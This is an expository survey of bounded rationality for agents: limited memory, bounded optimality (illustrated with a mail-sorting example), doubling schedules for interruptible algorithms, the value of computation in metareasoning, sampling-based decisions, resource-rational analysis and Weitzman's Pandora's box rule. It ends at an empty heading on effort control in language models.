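An agent with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ possible states. If each percept is one of two symbols, there are more possible histories than states after M + 1 cycles. Some different histories must then leave the agent in the same state, and it will treat them alike from then on. AIXI avoids this because it keeps its whole history and uses all of it to choose each action. A robot can't do the same for long, since a camera that records one megabyte per second produces about 32 terabytes a year.

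Limited memory can make it worthwhile to keep learning even when the world never changes. Suppose a building has 20 numbered rooms, each with two buttons. One button always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and the left button pays 1 in half the rooms. An agent spends 100 cycles in a room before moving to another. With 20 bits of memory, it could learn which button pays 1 in each room and then stop learning.

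An agent with only one bit of memory earns 0.5 per cycle on average if it settles permanently on one button. If it instead uses the bit to remember which button last gave a reward, and switches whenever it gets nothing, it loses at most one reward per visit to a room and earns at least 0.99 per cycle. This agent forgets each room's correct button as soon as it enters a room with a different one, and never arrives at a final policy. Researchers call this approach tracking.

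Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024), in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that many real problems resemble the one-bit case. They hypothesize that the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can neither perceive the world's full state nor represent the best action for every state. It should therefore keep adapting its approximate solution to its current situation. They expect this to remain true as computers become more powerful. One reason to agree is that the world contains other agents, whose computers are also becoming more powerful.

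The hypothesis is less convincing as a claim about every task. Seven-piece chess is a small world, and a complete table leaves nothing to learn. A world can also be vast but regular enough for a small agent to capture the parts that matter. How well the hypothesis fits a task depends on how much an agent would gain from details it has no room to store.

### An agent inside a bigger world

Most experiments on continual learning impose a memory limit by hand. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the limit from the agent's place in the world. The paper's environment can simulate any algorithm, and each part of it changes according to the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. The agent occupies a finite region of this environment, which is always larger than the agent. Some cells in the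 region hold the agent's inputs, some its outputs and some its internal state, and the environment's rule carries out the agent's computations.

They define a quantity called interactivity, which compares the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's next T inputs and outputs with and without knowledge of the past:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the future given the past. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its future is simple. An agent that acts on coin flips also scores close to zero because its past doesn't help to predict its complex future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex yet follows from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that, up to constants, the highest possible score is at least a fixed fraction of the agent's capacity and at most all of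 it, so a larger agent can always use its extra capacity.

Since K is not computable, the practical version uses prediction errors. One copy of the agent's predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and the score is the difference between their squared errors:

score = Σ (error of frozen copy)² − (error of learning copy)², over the next few steps

An agent that maximises this score must keep finding behaviour that it cannot yet predict but can learn to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent does worse if it stops learning. This is partly true by definition, because the two copies are identical if the predictor stops learning, which makes the score zero. The theorem therefore gives little support to the big world hypothesis for agents that pursue ordinary rewards. They speculate, however, that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could also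 learn any behaviour at or below that level, including behaviour that earns reward.

The experiments had no outside environment. At each step, a neural network received its own previous action (a list of 1,000 numbers) and produced the next one. A linear predictor tried to forecast the network's future actions. The network planned 10 actions ahead, made one adjustment to raise its score, and acted. The predictor then learned from the result.

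Networks with only linear layers kept their scores up and produced slowly changing waves. Making them wider helped slightly, and making them deeper, up to four layers, helped a great deal. Networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component that replaces negative numbers with zero, collapsed and produced no predictable pattern, even though nonlinear networks can represent far more kinds of behaviour. But planning 10 steps through four layers is like training a network 40 layers deep, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability could explain part of the difference. The experiments show, though only on one artificial task, that extra capacity is useless if the learning method can't keep using it.

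AIXI keeps everything it learns in the history that it feeds into an equation that never changes. An embedded agent has to store what it learns in a state of fixed size, so new lessons eventually overwrite old ones.

### Designing for limited memory

An agent can sometimes discard its history without losing much. To predict the flips of a coin with an unknown but fixed bias, for example, it needs only the counts of heads and tails. After a million flips, the two counts take about 40 bits to store and are as useful for prediction as the full million-bit record.

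Compression can also help the agent learn in the first place. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, points out that raw observations almost never repeat. If every image of 100 black or white pixels were equally likely, an agent that saw ten per second for 80 years would have about one chance in four billion of seeing the same one twice. The agent can learn from experience only if it treats different images as the same kind of thing. Real images are far less random than this, but the argument still applies to detailed ones. Li also claims that physical limits make language and logic necessary, which is much more speculative.

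An agent that can't compress everything has to choose what to keep. An item is worth storing if the agent is likely to need it again and it would be hard to recompute or relearn. Agents rarely know what they will need, but simple rules can work well. In *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules* (1985), Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan compared the rule of discarding whatever has gone unused for longest with an algorithm that is given every request in advance but has half as much memory. Apart from a fixed number at the start, the simple rule has less than twice as many misses (requests for items not in memory) as the other algorithm.

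External storage can also loosen the memory limit. Lewandowski and colleagues note that a finite automaton must eventually return to an earlier state, which restricts the patterns it can produce on its own. But a Turing machine is a finite set of rules with an unlimited tape, so a small agent that can write notes in its surroundings and read them back can carry out computations far too large for its internal memory. Access is slower, however, and the agent has to find the right note. A chess program could query an endgame table on a distant server instead of storing its own copy, but a 50-millisecond reply would take about 500,000 times as long as a typical read from main memory.

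An agent that keeps learning must also decide how quickly to forget. Suppose it estimates a coin's bias by moving its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. With a fraction of 1%, the estimate for a fair coin is typically off by about 3.5 percentage points, and after a sudden change in the bias it takes 69 flips to close half the gap between the estimate and the new bias. With a fraction of 10%, this takes only seven flips, but the estimate for a fair coin is typically off by about 11 points. The better fraction depends on how often the bias changes, which the agent may also have to learn.

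## Designing the best agent for a given machine

An agent with limited memory has to discard some of what it observes, and an agent with limited time often has to act before it has found the best action. Designers still need a way to judge whether such agents are good. Since the 1950s, theorists have moved from defining a good agent as one that takes the best action, to one that weighs the value of an action against the time and computation needed to find it, to one that runs the best program its particular machine can run.

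### From the best action to the best program

A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. Finding that action can be infeasible even when there are only a few options. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) considers an agent that knows exactly how the evidence arises but not what it implies. For example, an investor may understand how a company's accounts and audits produce its published figures, yet not know how much more likely those figures are if the company is healthy than if it is failing. Liu proved that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method always finds the best action, unless one action is best in every situation.

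Accepting a slightly worse action doesn't make the choice much easier to compute in the worst case. Suppose buying shares pays 10 if the company is healthy and 1 if it is failing, selling pays 1 if it is healthy and 10 if it is failing, and doing nothing pays 7 either way. An investor who ignores the evidence and does nothing always achieves at least 70% of the best possible expected payoff. If P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee even 71% after every possible report. A method that is allowed to fail occasionally can do better by simulating many healthy and failing companies, but only if the number of possible reports is small. Because this is a worst-case result, ordinary evidence may be much easier to interpret.

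In the 1950s, Herbert Simon and I. J. Good both argued that a theory of rational choice should account for the computation that choosing requires. Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, treated limits on computation as constraints on the choice, like a limit on how fast an animal can run. The chooser in his model sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it, a strategy now called satisficing. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer of $15,000 or more, raising the level if good offers come easily and lowering it if they don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon at first saw this as a poor substitute for maximising, used by people who "have not the wits to maximize". Good kept the idea of maximising. His type II rationality maximises expected utility after taking into account the time and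 effort spent deliberating.

Russell and Subramanian saw a difficulty in applying Good's idea to one decision at a time. Suppose a chess program has a minute to choose a move. A type II rational program would examine exactly those lines of play that lead it to the best choice within the minute. But finding those lines also takes computation, often more than choosing the move. If this extra computation doesn't count against the minute, the standard is again one that no real program can meet. If it does count, the program has to choose how much of it to do, and that choice raises the same problem.

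One solution is to optimise the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. The program produces all of the agent's deliberations, so a simple rule for choosing which lines of play to examine in a game can be the best available even if it wastes time in some positions. Designers also control the program directly, whereas they influence deliberations and actions only through it.

### The definition of bounded optimality

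Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and E a class of environments with a probability for each. A program is bounded optimal if it is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L

where V(l, M, E) is the average utility of what happens when program l runs on machine M in those environments. The utility depends on what happens in the world, including whatever goes wrong while the program is still computing. A slow program therefore gets a low score if slowness does harm, with no need for a separate penalty on running time.

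On a machine with finite memory, some program must meet this standard. Russell and Subramanian's example is a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory playing tournament chess. The memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 programs. Because that number is finite, at least one program has an average score that no other exceeds, though nobody knows which. Perfect rationality, by contrast, requires the best of all possible agent functions, and usually no program on the machine can produce that function in time.

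The best program for a small machine can differ from an unlimited agent that stops early. Russell and Subramanian mention a result about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always gives a player a better result in a single round. If two unlimited players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, both should defect in the last round, since nothing follows it. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But in 1985 Abraham Neyman found that players with limited memory can have a stable, almost fully cooperative arrangement, which leaves both better off. A player with fewer than 100 internal states cannot count the rounds of steady cooperation, so it cannot tell which one is the last.

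### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian worked out bounded-optimal programs for a simplified machine that sorts mail. A camera scans each letter, and the machine can run several neural networks that read the postal code, each with a known accuracy and running time. When time runs out, the machine follows the most accurate network that has finished. If none has finished, the letter goes into a reject bin. The designer chooses which networks to run and in what order.

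Suppose there are only two networks. The fast one takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, and the slow one takes 4 seconds and is right 90% of the time. A correctly sorted letter scores 1, and a missorted or rejected one scores 0. The table gives the average score per letter under different kinds of time pressure.

| Time pressure | Fast only | Slow only | Fast, then slow |
|---|---|---|---|
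| Next letter always arrives after 4.5 seconds | 0.60 | **0.90** | 0.60 |
| No deadline, each second costs 0.05 | 0.55 | **0.70** | 0.65 |
| No deadline, each second costs 0.20 | **0.40** | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Next letter equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds | 0.54 | 0.54 | **0.69** |

With a known deadline, the best program is always a single network, the most accurate one that finishes in time. With a fixed penalty per second, it is also a single network, the one with the highest accuracy after subtracting the penalty for its running time. Running both networks is better only when the deadline is unpredictable. In the last row, the next letter has a 40% chance of arriving after the fast network has finished but before the slow one has, and a 50% chance of arriving after both have finished, so the average score is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69.

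With more networks, the designer needs an efficient way to choose among sequences. Russell and Subramanian proved that there is always a best sequence that runs its networks in order of increasing accuracy. For 40 networks, this still leaves 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences. Building the best sequence from stored partial results takes only about a million steps if the networks take 1 to 40 seconds each.

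In simulations with 40 networks and randomly arriving letters, both the best sequence and the best single network did the most useful work per second when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better, with no extra hardware. Its lead grew as arrival times became more irregular. Russell and Subramanian concluded that an agent facing unexpected demands should have a range of responses, from quick and rough to slow and careful.

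The example proves that bounded-optimal agents can be built, but only for a very narrow class of programs. The designer knows the networks, their accuracies and their running times in advance, and only has to arrange the networks. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve in a larger space of programs.

### Allowing a constant factor in machine speed

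Strict bounded optimality is also fragile. The best program can become the second best if another program saves a single instruction, and two optimal programs may no longer be optimal once a few lines of code connect them. When computer scientists study ordinary algorithms, they avoid this problem by ignoring constant factors. They count sorting a list in about n log n steps instead of n² as progress, but not replacing one instruction with a slightly faster one.

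Russell and Subramanian's asymptotic bounded optimality applies the same tolerance to agents. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest score that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n), for every program l′ and every n > n₀

where kM is a version of the machine that is k times faster. In other words, a fixed increase in speed would make the program at least as good as any rival in the worst case, for all sufficiently complex environments.

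Suppose the best possible program needs n² steps to respond well in an environment of complexity n. A program that needs 3n² steps meets the standard, because a machine three times as fast would run it in the same time. A program that needs n³ steps may not, because it would need a machine n times as fast, and no constant speedup is enough for every n. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because deadlines in the world don't depend on how fast the program runs.

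The weakness of the definition is that k can be any constant, while an asymptotic result is useful to a designer only if the constant is small. Levin search meets the definition on many problems whose answers are quick to check, but its k is exponential in the length of the program it must find. AIXItl likewise needs a machine about 2ˡ times as fast as the agents it matches. Russell and Subramanian say that k should not be "enormous", but they don't include this condition in the formal definition.

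### Algorithms that can stop at any time

A contract algorithm needs to know in advance how long it may run. A route planner of this kind might use its time budget to decide how detailed a map to use, and produce no route until it has finished. An interruptible algorithm can be stopped at any time and return the best answer it has found so far, which is more convenient when nobody knows the deadline.

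A schedule of repeated runs turns a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The agent runs it with a budget of 1 second, then starts again with 2 seconds, then 4, and so on, keeping the answer from the longest completed run. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends, because the agent has spent the time but has no answer from that run yet.

| Budget of current run | Total time when it ends | Longest run completed before that | Ratio |
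|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

In general, the run with budget 2ʲ ends after a total of 2ʲ⁺¹ − 1 seconds, and the run before it had a budget of 2ʲ⁻¹. The ratio of that total to the earlier budget is 4 − 1/2ʲ⁻¹, which is always below 4 but approaches it as j grows. Once the first run has finished, the agent therefore always has an answer from a run that lasted at least a quarter of the elapsed time. On a machine four times as fast, its answer would be at least as good as the one it would have given on the original machine if it had known the deadline from the start.

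*Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) introduced this doubling schedule. Multiplying the budget by b each time gives a limiting ratio of b²/(b − 1), which is smallest at b = 2, where it equals 4, and is 4.5 at both b = 1.5 and b = 3. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing, 1999) proved that no schedule has a ratio below 4 on a single processor. With several processors, the agent can start a long run while shorter ones are still going. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) found that the best possible ratio for m processors is (m + 1)^((m + 1)/m)/m, or about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten.

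The ratio measures lost time, and the resulting loss in performance may be larger or smaller. A chess program that examines every continuation needs about 30 times as long to look one move further ahead, so with a quarter of the time it loses at most one move of depth. The factor of 4 is also a worst case for methods that start each run from scratch, and some methods can reuse work from earlier runs.

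Russell and Subramanian used the doubling schedule to build what they call a universal program. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program is at least as good as a program designed for any particular pattern of deadlines. In the mail-sorting simulation, a universal program with this fourfold speedup was faster and more accurate than the specialised programs at every arrival rate they tried.

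The same method makes it easier to combine programs. Suppose a robot has to interpret a camera image and then plan a route. Even if both programs are interruptible, the robot will have no route if it is interrupted before planning starts. The designer can work out the best way to divide each fixed time budget between vision and planning, then apply the doubling schedule to the whole system. The factor of 4 then applies only once, however many parts the system has. For systems whose parts form a simple tree, the time needed to find the best division grows in proportion to the number of parts.

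A universal program still needs a rule for when to stop. If it receives a signal at a deadline, it can stop then. If there is no deadline but the result loses value with each second, the program needs a target quality at which to stop, much like Simon's aspiration level. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a related gap in the software that runs today's AI agents. An operating system can limit a program's resources, but it cannot represent whether further computation is worth the resources it would use. Foster lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of these agents and regards it as a symptom of this gap.

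### A price for departing from a default

Bounded optimality requires a detailed description of the machine. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, proposed a more abstract theory that needs no such description. Their agent starts with a default policy, which gives each option x a probability p₀(x) before the agent has considered how good the options are. Deliberation changes these probabilities to p(x), and the agent pays a price for the change. It chooses p to maximise

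Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x))

The left-hand sum is the expected utility. The right-hand sum, known as relative entropy, measures how far the new policy departs from the default. The price per unit of departure is 1/β, so a large β means that deliberation is cheap. The best policy is

p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two options with utilities 1 and 0, and the default is to choose each half the time. The agent then chooses the better option with probability e^β/(e^β + 1). The final column subtracts the penalty for deliberation from the expected utility.

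| β | Chance of choosing the better option | Expected utility minus price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.93 |

At β = 1, always choosing the better option would subtract ln 2, or about 0.69, from the agent's score, leaving 0.31. This is worse than not deliberating, so the agent does better by allowing some mistakes. As β grows, its behaviour approaches perfect rationality. Its choices also depend on its default behaviour. If the agent chose the better option only 1% of the time by default, it would choose it only 17% of the time at β = 3.

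The logarithm in the formula follows from requiring that narrowing down the options in two steps use the same total resources as doing so in one. For example, choosing one of eight equally likely options must take three times the resources of choosing one of two, because it is equivalent to halving the options three times. Ortega and Braun compare this resource use with the work needed to push a gas molecule into a smaller part of a box.

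Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, notes that supporters value such information-based penalties because they assume little about how an agent works inside. That generality makes them worse at describing computation. If two chess moves are equally likely by default, the penalty for switching to the winning one is at most ln 2/β, whether a program could find the win in a microsecond or would need a billion years. A theorist could choose a different β for each position, but would then need a separate theory of how hard the positions are. The formula is better at describing how an agent's behaviour depends on a given penalty per unit of information than at explaining how much computation a decision takes. An agent that calculated the formula exactly would also have to know the utility of every option, and finding those utilities often takes the most computation.

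### Can anyone find the best program?

The main objection to bounded optimality is that finding the best program may be infeasible, because the hard computation moves from the agent to whoever or whatever designs it. A designer cannot test all 2^67,108,864 programs on an 8-megabyte machine, and proving that a best program exists does not identify it. Icard cites arguments that finding the best strategy for an agent with limited resources is often as hard as the task itself, and that evolution faces the same difficulty.

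The best program also depends on the environments the designer has in mind. In the mail-sorting example, the slow network is the best program if letters always arrive 4.5 seconds apart, but if they arrive 3.9 seconds apart, it never finishes and the machine rejects every letter. The class of environments can also be too narrow. If it contains only one predictable opponent, the best chess program may be a memorised list of winning moves. To get a generally intelligent agent from the definition, the designer has to specify a wide range of environments and their probabilities, and nobody knows how to do this well. Pei Wang, who regards coping with unforeseen tasks as essential to intelligence, could object that such a specification assumes too much.

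In reply to the first objection, Icard argues that bounded optimality is a standard for judging agents from outside. An agent can meet the standard without calculating anything about it, and the best policy may even be to act without deliberating. This answers the worry about an endless regress of decisions about how to decide. It does not help a designer find the best program, and Icard accepts that even theorists will be unable to find it in complex enough settings.

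For repeated tasks, the designer can search for a good program in advance. If it takes a trillion steps to find a good mail-sorting program and the machine then sorts a billion letters, the search adds only 1,000 steps per letter. This works well when the task stays the same and the designer can restrict the search to a manageable class of programs, as Russell and Subramanian did.

Learning can supply some of the knowledge that the designer lacks. Russell and Subramanian considered a sorting machine whose networks and accuracy estimates both come from training data. If each network's accuracy is within 0.02 of the best possible for its running time, and each accuracy estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the program built from them falls short of the optimum by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. With enough examples, these conditions hold with high probability, but only for classes of network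 that a known method can learn reliably. The theorem also assumes that future letters resemble the training data. Russell and Subramanian expected that an agent too small to learn everything it needs might never settle on one best program, and would have to keep rewriting itself as its knowledge went out of date.

A designer can also settle for a program that is optimal up to a constant factor. The doubling schedule removes the need to know the deadlines but requires a machine four times as fast. The designer still needs to know which actions are good, and no comparably small constant is known for that part of the problem. For a general agent, bounded optimality is therefore still a specification, as AIXI is. Its advantage over AIXI is that some program on the machine satisfies it, so a designer who improves a program's average score is moving towards an attainable goal.

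## Deciding how long to think

Bounded optimality is a standard for an agent's program as a whole, but the program must still decide, case by case, when to stop computing and act. A chess player may recapture a piece at once because every other move loses, then spend ten minutes on the next move. Computer scientists use the term metareasoning for reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop.

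### The value of a computation

A computation can improve a decision only if its result could change what the agent does. In 1968 Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed that programs should choose computations by how much each is likely to improve the decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea into a general theory in work including *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

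They define the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. *Learning to select computations* (2017) adds that stopping has a value of zero, so the agent should act when no computation has a positive value. A simpler version assumes that the agent will act immediately after one more computation, c:

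value of c = E[value of the best action after c] − value of the best action now − cost of c

The values of actions here are the agent's own estimates. Suppose it has to choose between action A, which it estimates at 0.60, and action B, at 0.50, and each computation costs 0.02. One decision cycle goes as follows:

1. Find the current best action, which is A.
2. List the possible computations. A closer look at A would move its estimate to 0.65 or 0.55, with equal odds. A closer look at B has a 25% chance of raising its estimate to 0.80 and a 75% chance of lowering it to 0.40.
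3. Estimate what each computation would gain. Looking at A gains nothing, because A stays ahead of B either way. Looking at B has a 25% chance of making the agent switch to an action worth 0.20 more, an expected gain of 0.05.
4. Subtract the cost, which leaves −0.02 for A and +0.03 for B.
5. If the highest result is positive, perform that computation, update the estimates and go back to step 1. Otherwise, take the current best action.

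The agent therefore looks at B. Whatever it finds, a closer look at A still can't change the choice.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved in *Selecting Computations* that an agent following the best policy performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per computation. The number in a single case can be far higher than this limit.

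Suppose one option succeeds half the time. Another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, and the agent can simulate it, losing 0.005 in utility per simulation. Perfect information would be worth about 0.083, so the agent should run at most 17 simulations on average. The best policy stops as soon as the numbers of successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average.

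About one time in 1,500, the two numbers are still equal after 18 simulations. The agent has then spent 0.09, which is more than perfect information was worth at the start. It should still continue, because it can't recover what it has spent and, with the numbers equal, it faces the same problem as at the start.

### The regress, and ways to end it

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, which leads to the regress that Russell and Subramanian saw in Good's type II rationality. Under the full definition, that value depends on which computations might follow, so calculating it exactly requires planning for every possible sequence of them, which can be harder than making the original decision.

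One way to avoid this problem is to look only one step ahead, as in the cycle above. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) used this method in a program for the board game Othello, and showed that the one-step assumption is untenable in general. The program still soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the result, and it examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions with the same formula.

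Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best policy also continues. However, the rule can stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change which action the agent prefers.

Fixed rules take even less computation to apply, almost none. A chess program can look six moves ahead in every position, spend a thirtieth of its remaining time on each move, or accept the first move it rates above some threshold. But it then spends as much computation on a forced recapture as on a difficult sacrifice.

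An agent that makes many similar decisions can instead learn when to stop. For example, a chess program could record how often further search changed its move, both when the two best moves had similar scores and when one was far ahead. It could then predict the value of more search from the gap between the scores. Most of the computation happens during training, and applying the learned rule takes very little time. None of these methods guarantees the best stopping decision, but they all end the regress by making that decision with little computation.

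A rule can also fail because it treats thinking like acting. Many Go programs chose which moves to simulate using UCT, an algorithm adapted from methods for choosing among slot machines. A gambler should mostly avoid a machine that seems to pay badly, since every try costs money. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and simulating a doubtful move again may be more informative than simulating the apparent best move for the hundredth time. Slot-machine algorithms also have no rule for stopping, because their designers assumed that play would go on forever. Hay and colleagues found that rules based on the value of computation did better, in single decisions and in Go.

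### When one sample is enough

Suppose an agent has to predict which of two outcomes will occur, and it considers every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely for the first outcome. It can imagine the situation unfolding, and each of these mental samples produces one of the two outcomes with its true probability.

With no samples, the agent is right half the time. If it takes one sample and predicts the same outcome, it is right 66.7% of the time. With three samples, the possible splits (3–0, 2–1, 1–2 and 0–3) are equally likely. The majority is right 80% of the time after a unanimous result and 60% of the time after a divided one, or 70% on average. For any odd number of samples n, the success rate is

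3/4 − 1/(4(n + 2))

Unlimited samples would therefore raise it only to 75%. The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement.

Going from one sample to three adds 3.3 percentage points, so the two extra samples are worthwhile only if the penalty for each is less than about 1.7 points. An agent can do slightly better by skipping the third sample when the first two agree, since the third cannot change the majority. With this rule, it takes only 1.33 extra samples on average, and they are worthwhile if the penalty for each is less than 2.5 points.

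The one-step rule fails here because it makes the agent stop after one sample, even if another would take almost no computation. A second sample can only confirm the prediction or produce a tie, and neither gives the agent a better choice than it already has, so the second sample's value under the rule is zero.

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) counts the time an agent spends sampling as time lost for acting. If acting takes one second and a correct choice earns $1, an agent that guesses can make 100 choices in 100 seconds and earn about $50. If it spends a second drawing one sample before each choice, it makes only 50 choices and earns about $33. The table applies the success rates above to slower actions.

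| Time to act ÷ time per sample | Best number of samples if errors cost nothing | Best number if an error loses $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 5 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 31 |

The agent should take no more than a few dozen samples, even when acting takes 1,000 times as long as drawing one. Vul and colleagues contrast this with Bernoulli's estimate that learning the odds with "moral certainty" would require more than 25,000 samples. Choosing well takes far fewer samples than knowing the odds, because the agent only has to find out which outcome is more likely.

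More samples help most with problems of moderate difficulty. If one outcome has a 70% chance, a single sample gives the right prediction 58% of the time, while unlimited samples would give it 70% of the time. If the outcome has a 99% chance, a single sample is right 98% of the time, so more samples can add only about one percentage point. If it has a 51% chance, even unlimited samples are right only 51% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

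### Do people think for the right length of time?

In many experiments, people choose an option about as often as it turns out to be right. If one lever pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, they pull the better lever on about 70% of tries, although always pulling it would earn more. Psychologists call this probability matching. An agent that based each choice on a single mental sample would behave the same way.

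If people match in order to save time, they should do it less when more money is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this in 25 earlier experiments, using people's choices to estimate how many samples they seemed to use. The estimated number rose with the stakes (correlation 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). This supports the theory only indirectly, because the experiments differed in many other ways and the estimates are based on the assumption that people decide by sampling, so they can't be used to test it.

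Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method for psychology. The researcher describes the problem a person faces, then proposes a set of mental operations and a cost for each. The next step is to find the strategy h that maximises

E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of the time and mental resources h uses]

The researcher compares its predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have already found good strategies for most decisions, which avoids the regress because people don't have to solve this equation in their heads.

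In experiments, people judging which way a cloud of dots is moving gather more evidence than the best policy would. In planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, and their individual planning steps matched the best strategy about 55% of the time. These results don't support the common view that people simply think too little.

A serious criticism is that researchers can choose the costs after seeing the behaviour. In the two-outcome problem, taking one sample is optimal if each sample costs 5 percentage points, and taking three is optimal if each costs 1 point. A researcher who can choose the cost freely could therefore call either choice rational. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that the method puts no limits on what counts as a constraint.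 Different studies assume that time, memory or attention is scarce, which invites over-fitting and "just-so" stories. Bates, Sims and Jacobs would use a single constraint everywhere, a limit on how much information the mind can carry.

The best answer to this criticism is a prediction made in advance. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer search for the best strategies in a gambling task where people had to click to reveal what each bet would pay. When one outcome was much more likely than the others and the stakes were low, the search produced a strategy that psychologists had not described before. People using it check only what each bet pays for the most likely outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment confirmed that people use the strategy in the situations where it is best. Such results are much stronger evidence than a cost fitted to old data, and researchers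 could get more of them by measuring costs in one task and using the same values to predict behaviour in another.

Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts resource rationality as a research method but not as a standard for how people ought to think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, reply to their critics that it is an advance in method. This claim about method is safer, because showing that a strategy saves effort does not show that the person has the right goals or that the researcher has estimated the effort correctly.

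### The Pandora's box rule

Sometimes thinking produces new options instead of better estimates of the old ones, as when an engineer works out one possible design after another. In 1979 Weitzman solved a problem of this kind, which *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) describes. An agent faces closed boxes, each containing a prize. It knows the odds of each possible prize in each box but must pay to open a box and see what it holds, and in the end it can keep only one prize.

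Weitzman's rule gives each box a threshold z, the value at which the expected further gain from opening it equals the cost:

E[max(x − z, 0)] = cost

where x is the unknown prize. *Competitive Information Design for Pandora's Box* (2021) sets out the procedure. The agent opens boxes in order of their thresholds, highest first, and stops when its best prize so far exceeds the threshold of every unopened box.

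Suppose an agent can open any number of boxes, each costing 0.02 to open and holding a prize drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the best prize so far is z, the next one beats it with probability 1 − z, and by an average of (1 − z)/2 when it does, so the expected gain from opening another box is (1 − z)²/2. This equals the cost of 0.02 when z = 0.8, so the agent should stop at the first prize above 0.8. One prize in five is that high, so the search takes five draws on average. The agent ends up with an average prize of 0.9 and pays an average of 0.10 to find it, for a net of 0.8. If each draw cost 0.08, the threshold would fall to 0.6 and the search would take 2.5 draws on average.

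The threshold is set by comparing one more draw with stopping. Looking only one step ahead gives the best possible policy here because each draw produces a complete option. In the sampling problem it may not, because two samples may be useful only together.

When the boxes differ, the rule can favour one that costs more and has a lower average prize. Suppose box A costs 0.02 to open and contains either 0.5 or 0.7, with equal odds. Box B costs 0.04 and contains 1 with probability 20%, but otherwise nothing. B's average prize is only 0.2, compared with 0.6 for A, but its threshold is 0.8, compared with 0.66 for A. The agent should open B first, because if it finds the 1 it doesn't need to open A.

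Weitzman's rule applies to a narrow class of problems. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) points out that it doesn't cover the many cases where the agent benefits from several of the prizes. The rule also assumes that the agent must open a box before taking its prize, but someone making a decision can usually choose an option without examining it further. When the agent can take a box unopened, no simple ranking of the boxes is always best. But the better of two simple policies, following Weitzman's rule or taking the box with the highest average prize without opening it, always achieves at least half of the best possible payoff.

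Hay and colleagues give an example of how rankings fail. Option 1 is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal odds. Examining either option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If there are no other good options, the agent should examine option 1 first. If there is also a third option that is certain to be worth 1, it should examine option 2 first. Which option to examine first therefore depends on a third option whose value is already known.

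### Effort control in language models and agents

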